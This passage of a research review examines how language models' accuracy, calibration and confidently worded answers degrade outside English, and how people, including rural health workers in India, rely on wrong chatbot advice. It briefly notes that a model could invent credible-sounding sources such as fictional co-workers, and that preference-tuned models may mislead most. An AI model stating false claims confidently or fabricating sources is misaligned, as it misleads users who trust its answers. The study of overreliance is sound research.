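The large differences between base models existed before any fine-tuning, so they must come from earlier training. For Qwen3.8, the first 2,000 Tamil items recovered almost 6 points, and the next 6,000 recovered only 2 more. In Thai, 2,000 items reduced the loss from 8.2 to 5.8 points, and 8,000 reduced it no further. Gemma 4, which had lost little to begin with, gained nothing measurable in any language.

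Skills learned in English sometimes carried over. The next table shows Qwen3.8's accuracy in Tamil on four tasks for which it had no Tamil training data.

| Task in Tamil | No training on the task | Training on the task in English |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 56% | 84% |
| Deciding when to use a tool | 71% | 91% |
| Judging whether a text is relevant to a search | 94% | 67% |
| Recognising toxic text | 53% | 50% |

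English examples were enough to teach the model maths and tool use in Tamil, but they ruined its existing ability to judge search relevance. Accuracy in English changed by less than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem.

No mix of data reduced Qwen3.8's Tamil loss below about 12 points, and training all the parameters was no better. Du and colleagues conclude that each base model has a limit below which training cannot reduce the loss, but their own table casts doubt on this. Qwen3.5 started with a Tamil loss of 16.3 points, and they reduced it to 9.6 at best, using twelve times the usual amount of data. Other developers' models built on Qwen3.5 lose only 4.6 points. Some kind of further training evidently closes most of the gap, but those developers have not disclosed their training data.

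Fine-tuning improved calibration more than accuracy. Gemma 4's ECE outside English fell from 17% to about 10%, but its accuracy loss hardly changed. Even English-only training helped, reducing the growth in Qwen3.8's overconfidence outside English from 2.5 points to 0.9. Hossen and colleagues note that examples in several languages had also partly reduced miscalibration in older question-answering models.

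Huang and colleagues found that English-centred tuning instead made models overconfident in other languages. This is probably because they trained models to imitate replies, while Du and colleagues trained them to put probability on the right option, which is what the calibration test measures. If so, the training objective strongly affects confidence in Tamil, even when the amount of Tamil text stays the same.

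The 2,000 Tamil items could come from almost any task. But the public training sets that Du and colleagues collected covered only four of their 17 task types in Tamil and six in Swahili, compared with ten across all languages. Languages with less text than these two probably have training sets for even fewer task types.

### Translating the question into English

A service can also translate each question into English first, without changing the model. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three commercial decision models, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The models had to choose which of 59 things a user wanted a voice assistant to do. The same 1,000 requests existed in 51 languages, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini translated the 50,000 that were not in English. The system acted on answers with at least 90% confidence and passed the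 other requests to a person. The table shows approximate results for 1,000 Swahili requests, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Swahili | 339 | 21 | 640 |
| OpenAI, translated | 539 | 41 | 420 |
| Microsoft, Swahili | 389 | 21 | 590 |
| Microsoft, translated | 685 | 35 | 280 |
| Perplexity, Swahili | 461 | 19 | 520 |
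| Perplexity, translated | 714 | 46 | 240 |

Translation made the models much more confident, and most of the increase was justified. Average accuracy across all 50 languages rose by 2 to 5 points. But in Swahili the system acted on more wrong answers, about twice as many for two of the models. With a threshold chosen in each language to keep errors at 5%, the share of requests the system handled was still 7 to 14 percentage points higher in English than in the average translated language, down from 17 to 19 points before translation.

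People had translated these requests from English, so translating them back could restore the original wording, and about 18% of the translations back into English matched it exactly. Yao and colleagues therefore also used requests that speakers of Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and Zulu had written themselves, 640 in each language. Translating these into English raised accuracy from 84% to 89% for OpenAI's model, from 81% to 91% for Perplexity's and from 70% to 92% for Microsoft's. This is strong evidence that much of the error came from misreading the language, at least for short everyday requests.

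This works less well on questions that require knowledge. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) tested two small models on questions in the original language, in English, or in both. The English text came from the tests themselves, which amounts to a perfect translation. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B in Urdu and Yorùbá.

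| Language of the question | Reading, accuracy | Reading, ECE | Exams, accuracy | Exams, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu or Yorùbá | 46% | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| English | 85% | 6% | 36% | 18% |
| Both | 82% | 9% | 45% | 18% |

English text improved accuracy on both reading comprehension and the exams. It improved calibration on reading comprehension but worsened it on the exams, probably because the model could now interpret questions that it still could not answer correctly.

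The other model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored 44% on reading both when the questions were in English and when they were not. The English score is hard to believe, because the model scored 82% with English text in the high-resource group, and the English text should be much the same whichever language it replaces. Some of the model's replies to English questions were blank, so a formatting fault may explain the low score.

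Models can be less accurate on text machine-translated into English than on original English text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), machine translation into English raised a Llama model's fact-checking accuracy from 18% to 51% in Romanian and from 25% to 64% in Greek, still below the 80% it scored on the English originals. A Qwen model gained only 8 points in Romanian and 4 in Greek.

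Translating first needs no marked answers, but it does need a good translator for the language. Translation systems learn largely from text that exists in two languages, which is scarce for languages that have little text of any kind. After translation, Khmer had the smallest share of requests handled automatically with all three models that Yao and colleagues tested. A chatbot would also have to translate its reply back, a step that tests with fixed options don't include.

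### Supplying documents

Retrieval can supply a fact that a model lacks by finding a relevant document and including it with the question. The fact-checking experiment approximates perfect retrieval, because the models received the right evidence with each claim. Llama's accuracy was still 62 points lower in Romanian than in English, so having the evidence did not make up for difficulty in reading it.

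Real searches can also return the wrong document. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested several ways of searching in more than one language, and answering without a search was often close to the best option in Telugu and Bengali. In the South African study by Ralethe and Buys, supplying relevant facts halved the gap, but a real search would probably help less.

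Retrieval requires documents instead of marked answers. Low-resource languages have few documents by definition, so a system would often have to search in English and rely on the model to connect an English document with a Bengali question.

These results concern accuracy, and adding documents could either improve or worsen calibration. A relevant document would justify higher confidence, but a plausible document about the wrong county could raise a model's confidence in a wrong capital. An experiment could separate these effects by giving a model the same Bengali questions with the right document, with a misleading one and with none, and recording its confidence each time.

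## Confidence stated to users, and how people act on it

Most of the corrections described so far adjust probabilities that chatbot users never see. In a test by Yao and colleagues, an OpenAI model correctly recognised a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 98%, 52% and 30% respectively. A chatbot could answer all three requests with the same sentence, without showing the user this difference in confidence.

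### Three ways to get a statement of confidence

If a researcher asks a model in Bengali for the capital of Irion County and it answers "Harbor Beach", the researcher can then ask for its confidence as a percentage. But the model may write "90%" regardless of the probability it assigned to "Harbor Beach", or write something from which no program can extract a number. These percentages can be badly inflated even in English. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models got 16% to 29% of the questions right on a hard exam with ten options per question, but their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

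The researcher can instead ask the model whether the answer "Harbor Beach" is true and use P(True), the probability that the model replies "True". A user would see this probability only if the service displayed it.

Researchers can also let the model choose its own wording and have people judge how certain it sounds, which comes closest to ordinary use. However, many answers are plain statements that express neither certainty nor doubt, such as "The capital is Harbor Beach", and researchers have to decide how much confidence such statements convey.

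### Confident wording in Hindi

In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) put 1,000 trivia questions to GPT-3.5 in English and five other languages and left the wording of its answers open. A native speaker of each language corrected the machine-translated questions, then labelled each answer for correctness and for whether it sounded confident, sounded uncertain or admitted ignorance.

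| Language | Right answers | Confidently worded answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.1% | 99.0% |
| German | 77.7% | 99.0% |
| Dutch | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Spanish | 70.0% | 97.9% |
| Hindi | 13.0% | 100% |
| Amharic | 0.5% | 27.8% |

Accuracy was 70 points lower in Hindi than in English, but the answers were worded no less confidently. In Amharic, 72% of answers were unintelligible, which a reader would notice at once.

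GPT-3.5 replied in English to 19% of the Hindi questions, and 44% of those replies were right. These correct replies account for about 8 percentage points of its 13% accuracy in Hindi, so only 5% or 6% of its other replies were right. A switch to English was therefore a better sign of a correct answer than anything in the wording.

The model's token probabilities were weakly to moderately related to correctness in every language except Hindi. In those other languages, the probabilities gave some indication of error that the model's wording did not convey to the reader. In Hindi, neither the probabilities nor the wording reliably indicated error.

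GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and only one person labelled the answers in each language. A newer test of a small model, Qwen3-4B, suggests that the problem persists. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the model responded appropriately to more than 90% of Chinese and Italian scenarios that justified certainty, but to only 44% of the Chinese scenarios and 64% of the Italian ones that called for doubt.

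### Stated percentages in five languages

*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three measures of confidence: token probabilities, P(True) and stated percentages. GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered about 4,300 general questions on trivia, maths, common sense and science. GPT-4 translated the questions from English into four languages, of which Thai has the least training text. The table shows the results for stated percentages.

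| Language | GPT-3.5, ECE | GPT-3.5, AUROC | Llama 3.1, ECE | Llama 3.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 71% | 32% | 65% |
| French | 26% | 70% | 27% | 60% |
| Japanese | 28% | 72% | 39% | 65% |
| Chinese | 28% | 68% | 36% | 59% |
| Thai | 37% | 71% | 38% | 67% |

GPT-3.5's calibration error was almost twice as high in Thai as in English, but its percentages separated right answers from wrong ones equally well in both. A correction fitted to Thai could therefore have removed much of the error. (Aya-13B's nearly identical ratings in low-resource languages, by contrast, could not sort answers at all.)

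Xue and colleagues conclude that models are best calibrated in English on general questions. This holds for GPT-3.5, but Llama was about as well calibrated in French as in English, averaged across all three methods. A program marked the answers by matching text, and any correct Thai answers it rejected would have inflated the calibration error.

Models may state slightly lower confidence for any text that is not in English, whether or not they handle it worse. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were to read and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. Converted to percentages, the ratings averaged 81% for English texts and 77% for texts in other languages. This reduction was too small for Greek textbooks, where ratings rarely fell below 7 even though the models judged difficulty poorly. It was unnecessary for a French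 children's encyclopedia, where the models were right more often than on its English counterpart (95% compared with 89%) but gave a lower average rating (7.6 compared with 8.0).

### Questions tied to one culture

Xue and colleagues also tested Llama on 857 questions about the culture, history and geography of places where people speak each of the five languages. English lost some of its advantage on these questions. Accuracy tended to be higher when the language of the question matched its subject, for example when a question about Japan was in Japanese. Confidence was also more reliable in these cases, most clearly when the researchers measured it from token probabilities.

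They turned this into a method in which the model first identifies which culture a question is about, then answers in the matching language. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 77.7% for the best single language, which was evidently English, and ECE fell from 12% to 10%. The gain would be small for a service that already translates everything into English.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) wrote new culture-specific questions for *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* and found that the benefit of matching the language to the subject depends on how well models handle that language. When both the question and the requested answer were in the matching language, accuracy was 27 points higher for English subjects and 25 points higher for French than when neither was. There was no clear difference for Hindi and Korean subjects.

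Those comparisons reflect the models' general weakness in Hindi. After adjusting for that weakness, Yeom and colleagues found that using Hindi added about 19 points on Hindi-specific questions. The models may have learned facts from Hindi text that are easier to retrieve in Hindi, but they handled the language so poorly that users gained nothing overall from using it.

Yeom and colleagues found that calibration improved only slightly when the question and requested answer were both in the subject's language. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.4% in that case. When neither was in the subject's language, ECE was 27.0% if the question and answer were in different languages and 28.5% if they were in the same one. They measured confidence only with P(True), and Xue and colleagues had also found that matching the language had a weaker effect with P(True) than with token probabilities.

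### The language of the self-check

Most multilingual tests change the language of the question, the answer and the request for confidence together. A real service may mix them, for example by using an English instruction to check a Hindi answer. Yeom and colleagues varied the three separately in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered 960 questions from each of three tests, in every combination of question language and requested answer language. Each model then checked every answer six times, once with the instruction in each language.

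They calculated confidence from the scores $z$ that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the first token of its verdict:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{True}}-z_{\text{False}})}}$$

If "True" scores 2 points higher than "False", for example, confidence is 88%. The two words stayed in English, and only the instruction around them changed.

Because the answers also stayed the same, changing the instruction's language could not affect accuracy, but it shifted average ECE by up to 4 percentage points. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three tests, and Korean or Chinese instructions gave the highest. AUROC changed by at most 2 points. Confidence in individual answers could change far more. For one correct French answer, it was 100% with an English or French instruction and below 0.1% with a Chinese or Hindi one.

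On Zhou and colleagues' Bengali maths problems, LLaMA 3's calibration error was 61 points lower with P(True) than with token probabilities. They suspected that the English wording of the P(True) check caused the difference. The average shift of 4 points that Yeom and colleagues found is far too small to explain it, although they did not test Bengali.

Asking for the answer in the language of the question, or of the check, raised AUROC by 2 to 3 points on two of the three tests but did not improve calibration. A service that checks Hindi answers with an English instruction may therefore be slightly worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. However, in a sample that people reviewed, only 61% of answers were in the requested language, and only 34% were when that language was English.

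How answers were marked mattered more than any of these choices. When a language model judged answers to exam questions, measured accuracy was 4 points higher in English than in Hindi. When the chosen letters were checked against the answer key, the gap was 20 points. The judge had accepted many wrong answers, so calibration results based on its marks would have hidden much of the overconfidence on Hindi questions. The 20-point gap is probably too large, because some Hindi questions had mistranslated or corrupted options.

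### Confidence in each word of a translation

A single percentage for a whole answer does not show which part is doubtful. In translation, a warning on individual words could help someone who cannot read the original. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested such warnings on translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. The translations came from Aya and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and human annotators had already marked the errors in them.

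They asked the model about its uncertainty in five ways: listing the parts it was unsure about, giving each word a number from 0 to 1, giving each word one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", giving each token a number, and giving each token a label. They did not tell the model that it had written the translation. The table compares two of these methods with internal measures, averaged over the five languages. F1 measures how well each method found the wrong tokens.

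| Method | Aya, F1 | Llama, F1 | Aya, ECE | Llama, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 4% | 6% | n/a | n/a |
| Token probability | 12% | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Entropy of token probabilities | 13% | 13% | 6% | 5% |
| Number for each word | 13% | 16% | 26% | 24% |
| Label for each word | 10% | 17% | 12% | 9% |

None of the methods detected errors well. Verbal labels were much better calibrated than numbers, so a model that has to state its confidence may do better to say "fairly certain" than "80%".

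The low calibration errors are less impressive than they look because, judging by the scores for random guessing, only about 4% to 6% of tokens were wrong. A model that called every word "very certain" would have an ECE of about 4% to 6%, as good as the best method in the table, without finding any errors. On development data, Llama's confidence was mostly too low, the opposite of what Krause and colleagues found in whole answers.

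Stated confidence had little or no correlation with the internal measures, so the two may catch different errors, and combining them might work better than using either alone. The study does not show whether translations into languages with less text than Hindi would be harder to check.

### Strongly worded answers that are wrong

Calibration scores use numerical confidence, but most people have to interpret phrases such as "I think" and "definitely". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often strongly worded answers are wrong and how often readers rely on such wording.

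Researchers tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models on 7,494 exam questions, using parallel versions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Models seldom express certainty or doubt without prompting, so each prompt included ten worked examples, five with a phrase expressing certainty and five with a phrase expressing uncertainty. Ten crowdworkers per language had supplied the phrases. They ran every question three times, with different examples each time.

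Three people per language rated the strength of GPT-4o's phrases, and the researchers sorted the phrases into weak ("it could be"), moderate ("it is likely") and strong ("it is definitely"). They trained classifiers on these ratings to label the Llama answers. The table gives the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong.

| Model | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
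| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.6% | 42.8% | 66.4% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |

Strong wording was some indication that an answer from GPT-4o was correct. In Mandarin, 18% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, while its overall error rate was 19% in English and 22% to 24% in the other languages. For the Llama models, strong wording was almost no indication of accuracy. The 70B model got 66% of its strongly worded German answers wrong, about the same as its error rate on all German questions.

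GPT-4o's overall error rate was 3 to 5 points higher outside English, and the error rate of its strongly worded answers was 4 to 7 points higher. The gap among strongly worded answers is roughly what one would expect if the model used strong wording in much the same way in every language but was less accurate outside English.

GPT-4o often left out the marker despite the examples. It included one in only 29% of English answers and 23% of Mandarin answers, compared with 89% of French answers, and the researchers dropped the answers without one. If GPT-4o added markers mainly to certain kinds of question, the results are not strictly comparable across languages, even though the original questions were parallel.

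### Whether readers rely on the wording

For the second part, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in English. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak markers in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Under each question, they saw the start of an AI reply, such as "It is most likely…", but not the answer. They then chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer later.

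They then multiplied the share of strong phrases that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong. For English and Japanese, this gives:

$$\text{English: } 0.6634 \times 0.1126 = 0.075$$

$$\text{Japanese: } 0.7891 \times 0.1485 = 0.117$$

The next table shows what this means for 1,000 strongly worded answers.

| Language | Wrong answers | Reliance on strong wording | Wrong answers relied on |
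|---|---|---|---|
| English | 113 | 66% | 75 |
| French | 160 | 55% | 87 |
| German | 154 | 62% | 95 |
| Japanese | 149 | 79% | 117 |

The risk of relying on a wrong answer was 1.57 times as high in Japanese as in English. The higher error rate contributed more to this (a factor of 1.32) than higher reliance did (a factor of 1.19). In French, people relied on strongly worded answers less than in English, but the risk was still higher than in English because more of the answers were wrong.

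### Why more hedging did not lower the risk in Japanese

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English. Weak phrases made up 59% of its confidence markers in Japanese, while 96% of those in English were moderate or strong. Participants still relied more on every kind of marker in Japanese than in English, including weak ones. Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with phrases such as "to omou" ("I think"), even when they are sure, so these phrases give readers little warning when a model is wrong.

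There is also a simpler reason. The risk product covers only strongly worded answers, so the number of hedged answers does not affect it. If GPT-4o had hedged 90% of its Japanese answers, the product would still have been 11.7% as long as the remaining strong answers were wrong equally often. The risk across all answers requires a sum over the three kinds of wording:

$$\text{total risk} = \sum_k s_k\, r_k\, e_k$$

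Here $s_k$ is the share of answers with wording of kind $k$, $r_k$ is how often people rely on that wording, and $e_k$ is how often those answers are wrong.

About 42% of GPT-4o's English markers were strong, so strongly worded errors that people would rely on make up about 3.1% of its English answers with markers. In Japanese, at most 41% of markers were strong, so the corresponding figure is at most 4.8%. It would be lower than the English figure if fewer than 27% of the Japanese markers were strong. The remaining risk comes from weak and moderate wording, which people relied on more in Japanese than in English. The experiment therefore shows that hedging protects Japanese readers less than English norms would suggest, but these estimates alone do not show that their total risk is higher.

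The product has other weaknesses. Its error rates come from exam questions, while its reliance rates come from geography trivia. Participants never saw an answer, so they could not reject one that looked wrong, as real readers sometimes can. But people relied even more on plain statements than on strong markers, and models usually write plain statements, so the risk from an ordinary chatbot answer could be higher than these figures suggest.

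The models Rathi and colleagues tested date from 2024. Du and colleagues found that the newest decision models' probabilities fall only about half as much as their accuracy outside English, but no one appears to have measured the newest chatbots' wording in a similar way. Rathi and colleagues also chose only high-resource languages, because they could recruit enough speakers. If half of a model's strongly worded answers in a low-resource language were wrong, readers would have to rely on only 15% of them to face the same risk as in English.

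### Health workers and wrong advice in Hindi

For *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) interviewed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who might use chatbots based on language models in their work but had never used one. All the materials were in Hindi, which has much less text online than English but far more than Yorùbá or Khmer.

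The workers saw mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered a health question, and said whether they would follow the advice. The researchers had deliberately made half of the answers wrong. Some questions had a clear official answer, such as when to give a vaccine. Others had answers that were harder to apply, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. In the clear cases, the workers said they would follow 84.7% of the right advice and 58.7% of the wrong advice. In the ambiguous cases, they said they would follow 61.7% of the wrong advice.

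The workers could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, which the calculation by Rathi and colleagues does not account for. If readers generally rely less on wrong answers than on right ones, that calculation overstates the risk.

The voice in which the chatbot gave its advice greatly affected how many wrong answers the workers followed. The table shows this using counts that match the published percentages.

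| Chatbot's voice | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 10 of 18 | 8 of 15 |
| What most local health workers do | 8 of 14 | 12 of 15 |
| Story about a fellow health worker | 18 of 20 | 16 of 16 |
| Health department guidelines | 1 of 11 | 1 of 14 |

The workers followed 34 of 36 wrong answers in the friendly colleague's voice but only 2 of 25 in the health department's. The counts are small and the voices were not spread evenly across the questions, but chance can hardly explain so large a difference. The workers followed about 90% of the department's right answers, so they were not simply ignoring it. Several said the formal style made them slow down and compare the advice with their training.

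One worker accepted the false claim that a child who misses a measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this before, but she assumed it was a new rule because the chatbot said a co-worker from her own health centre had given the same advice. Wadhwa and colleagues made up these co-workers for the experiment, and a language model could invent similar ones. The workers also liked the version that cited co-workers best, choosing it in 53 of 61 comparisons, so a developer who optimised for user preference could end up with the version that misleads people most.

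The study used only one language and did not vary expressions of certainty, so it cannot show whether the workers would have been more sceptical in another language, or whether "I think" would have made them check the answers that were wrong.

No comparable experiment appears to exist with speakers of a language such as Yorùbá, Amharic or Khmer, and their reliance on a model could be higher or lower. People who have often seen a chatbot fail in their language may trust it less. But they may also rely on it more, because the alternative in the experiment by Rathi and colleagues was to look up the answer, which is harder in a language with few web pages. A useful test would give bilingual speakers full answers from a current model in both languages, in the model's usual wording, and record which wrong answers they accept when checking takes real effort.

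## Fluency as a guide to correctness

Apart from hedges and tone, readers can also notice whether an answer is grammatical and reads naturally. In low-resource languages, models may write fluently even when they are wrong, so readers would lose this cue to error. The fluency would mislead them only if they took it as a sign of truth.

### When a fluent answer is more likely to be right

Fluency is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers are fluent more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

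$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right and 400 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that are fluent | 540 of 600 (90%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
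| Wrong answers that are fluent | 180 of 400 (45%) | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 1 |
| Accuracy of fluent answers | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy of disfluent answers | 21% | 60% |

Model A's grammar tends to break down when it has misunderstood the question, so readers will judge its answers more accurately if they trust the fluent ones more. Model B writes equally well whether it is right or wrong, so its fluency is no guide to correctness. A reader used to Model A would give a fluent answer from Model B a 75% chance of being right, when the actual chance is 60%.

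The likelihood ratio is also 1 for a model that always writes badly, so a reader who dismissed its clumsy answers would dismiss right and wrong ones at the same rate.

Even a useful cue cannot make up for low accuracy. The four models that Datta and colleagues tested named the right capital for 28% of places in Bengali. If right answers were fluent twice as often as wrong ones, a fluent answer there would still have only a 44% chance of being right. (Their answers were single names, which leave almost no prose to judge.)

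### Trust after a clumsy or misleading translation

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, ran a pilot study of how translation errors affect trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages. Participants rated their trust in the system before and after seeing a human translation of each passage. Everyone saw the same good translations except in fourth place, where 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a disfluent one, and 28 saw a misleading one that read well but changed the original meaning.

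Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation. It fell by 0.21 after the misleading one, not significantly different from the change after a good translation. By a rough calculation, the difference between the disfluent and misleading groups' drops is 2.2 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. People's trust in the misleading translation itself did not fall when they saw the human version.

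Participants may have lost trust in the disfluent translation because it was useless rather than because it was clumsy. They chose between two summaries of each passage. Of those who chose correctly for all the good translations, half chose wrongly for the disfluent one, no better than guessing. Martindale and Carpuat also did not check whether participants understood the human translation, so some may never have realised they had been misled. The study used only one passage for each kind of error, and participants had nothing at stake.

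Trust recovered fully after one more good translation. If that holds for chatbots, an occasional broken sentence in Yorùbá would make readers cautious only briefly.

People who need a translation often cannot check its meaning. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, cite a hospital instruction to stop a kidney medicine until the patient had spoken to a doctor. Google Translate translated it into Chinese as an instruction to keep taking the medicine until then. They also interviewed 20 clinicians in the United States. One surgeon used Google Translate only for Spanish, where it was possible to check the result. A family doctor used it out of desperation, often for rarer languages when no interpreter was available.

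Deng and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that users may not lower their trust when they switch to a language with less training text. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer in their own language can at least notice if it makes no sense.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists have studied a related effect, in which statements that are easier to read seem truer. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at chance level.

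*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes a common explanation, that people have learned from experience that true information is easier to process. In the terms used above, they learn a likelihood ratio greater than 1 in one setting and apply it in another.

The evidence for the colour effect has weakened. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which colour contrast did not affect judged truth, even though people read the high-contrast statements faster. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with published ones, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought. Repetition, which also makes statements easier to process, has a larger and better-documented effect.

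Other cues can matter more than ease of processing. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants judged statements by the credibility of the source. Added pictures, which presumably made the statements easier to process, had no effect. The health workers in Rajasthan likewise responded strongly to the voice in which a chatbot gave its advice.

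Difficult text does not necessarily make people think harder. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled an earlier experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found that hard-to-read fonts did not help people solve the problems. Clumsy prose might therefore make readers trust an answer less without prompting them to check it.

These experiments all changed how statements looked, how often people saw them or who had made them, whereas a model's errors in Bengali or Hausa affect grammar and word choice. The most direct evidence that people use fluency as a cue is still Martindale and Carpuat's pilot study, which tested readers of English.

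### Translations that read well and mean something else

Translation is a good place to look for fluent errors because the output can be compared with the source text. About 1% of the machine-translated segments submitted to a 2016 competition were misleading in Martindale and Carpuat's sense. The rate can be much higher for languages with less data.

In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied translation between English and 32 other languages. They counted two kinds of hallucination. Detached translations are largely fluent but have little or no connection with the source, while oscillatory ones wrongly repeat words or phrases. The table shows the average share of translations that were hallucinations, by how much data was available for the language pair. M2M is a family of dedicated translation models, and SMaLL100 is a compact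 model trained to imitate the largest of them.

| Model | Low-resource | Medium-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

A few very bad language pairs raise the low-resource averages. For the largest M2M model, the median hallucination rate was only 2.2%. The training method also mattered. SMaLL100, which was trained on equal amounts of text for every language pair, hallucinated far less than the larger models in low-resource pairs.

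Most hallucinations in the better-resourced pairs were repetitions, which a reader would notice at once. Errors in the low-resource pairs were more frequent and, because detached translations were more common there, harder to spot. But Guerreiro and colleagues identified detached translations mainly by measuring how little the output depended on the source. Nobody rated their fluency, so some may have been clumsy as well as wrong.

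These translation systems are now obsolete, but newer language models make similar errors when text in the source language is scarce enough. For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 recipes from people in rural eastern India, in ten languages they describe as endangered. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, translate some of the recipes into English. For nearly all models and languages, the translations scored higher for fluency than for adequacy (how much of the original meaning they preserved).

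One cook wrote that she was going to make a curry of star fruit and fish, but Google's Gemini translated this into a natural English sentence about bamboo shoot and fish. In Bodo and Kaman Mishmi, models invented whole recipes, replacing silkworms with mushrooms or chicken curry.

Results improved when the prompt included background on the language, sample translations and advice on preserving cultural terms. Gemini then got the star fruit right, but it still listed a chopping board among the utensils, although cooks in these communities rarely use one.

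These errors are fluent because the output is in English. The model can write English well even when it misunderstands Bodo, so the quality of the prose tells an English reader almost nothing about whether the recipe is right. A service that translates Bodo questions into English before answering them could fail in the same way. The study does not show that models write fluent falsehoods in Bodo itself.

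The scores are also uncertain. Joshi and colleagues used only three recipes per language, and language models did most of the scoring. The paper names Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the best-scoring translator, as the judge in one passage, but names Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in another. The invented recipes are stronger evidence than the averages, because anyone who compares them with the human translations can see the errors.

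### Training fluency without teaching facts

Developers can also improve a model's writing in a language without adding knowledge. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, did this in Norwegian. Developers often tune models for smaller languages on example replies machine-translated from English, which can make their writing unnatural. Samuel and colleagues avoided this in three steps:

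1. They started with a model that Samuel and others had trained further on Norwegian text in earlier work.
2. They tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations, so that it learned to respond to requests.
3. They gave it requests translated into Norwegian, had it write several replies to each, and rewarded the replies that another model judged best.

The model therefore never trained on a translated reply. The judge scored qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, and the reward did not target fluency.

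Five native speakers compared replies to 100 requests. The new model beat a version tuned on translated replies in 67.5% of comparisons, with ties counting half. It beat Mistral Nemo, which had served as its judge, in 91.8%.

Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with other judges. They measured reading comprehension with Norwegian questions about a passage, and fluency with an automatic scorer that matched the native speakers' preferences in 85.5% of clear cases. The table shows results for five of the eight judges.

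| Judge | Judge's comprehension | Judge's fluency | Fluency of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |
| Mistral Large, 123 billion | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |

The largest Qwen model had the best comprehension score of the eight judges but wrote much worse Norwegian than Llama 3.3. Across all eight, the correlation between comprehension and fluency is about −0.14, although their comprehension scores hardly differ. A Norwegian reader who assessed these models by their prose would underrate Qwen's comprehension.

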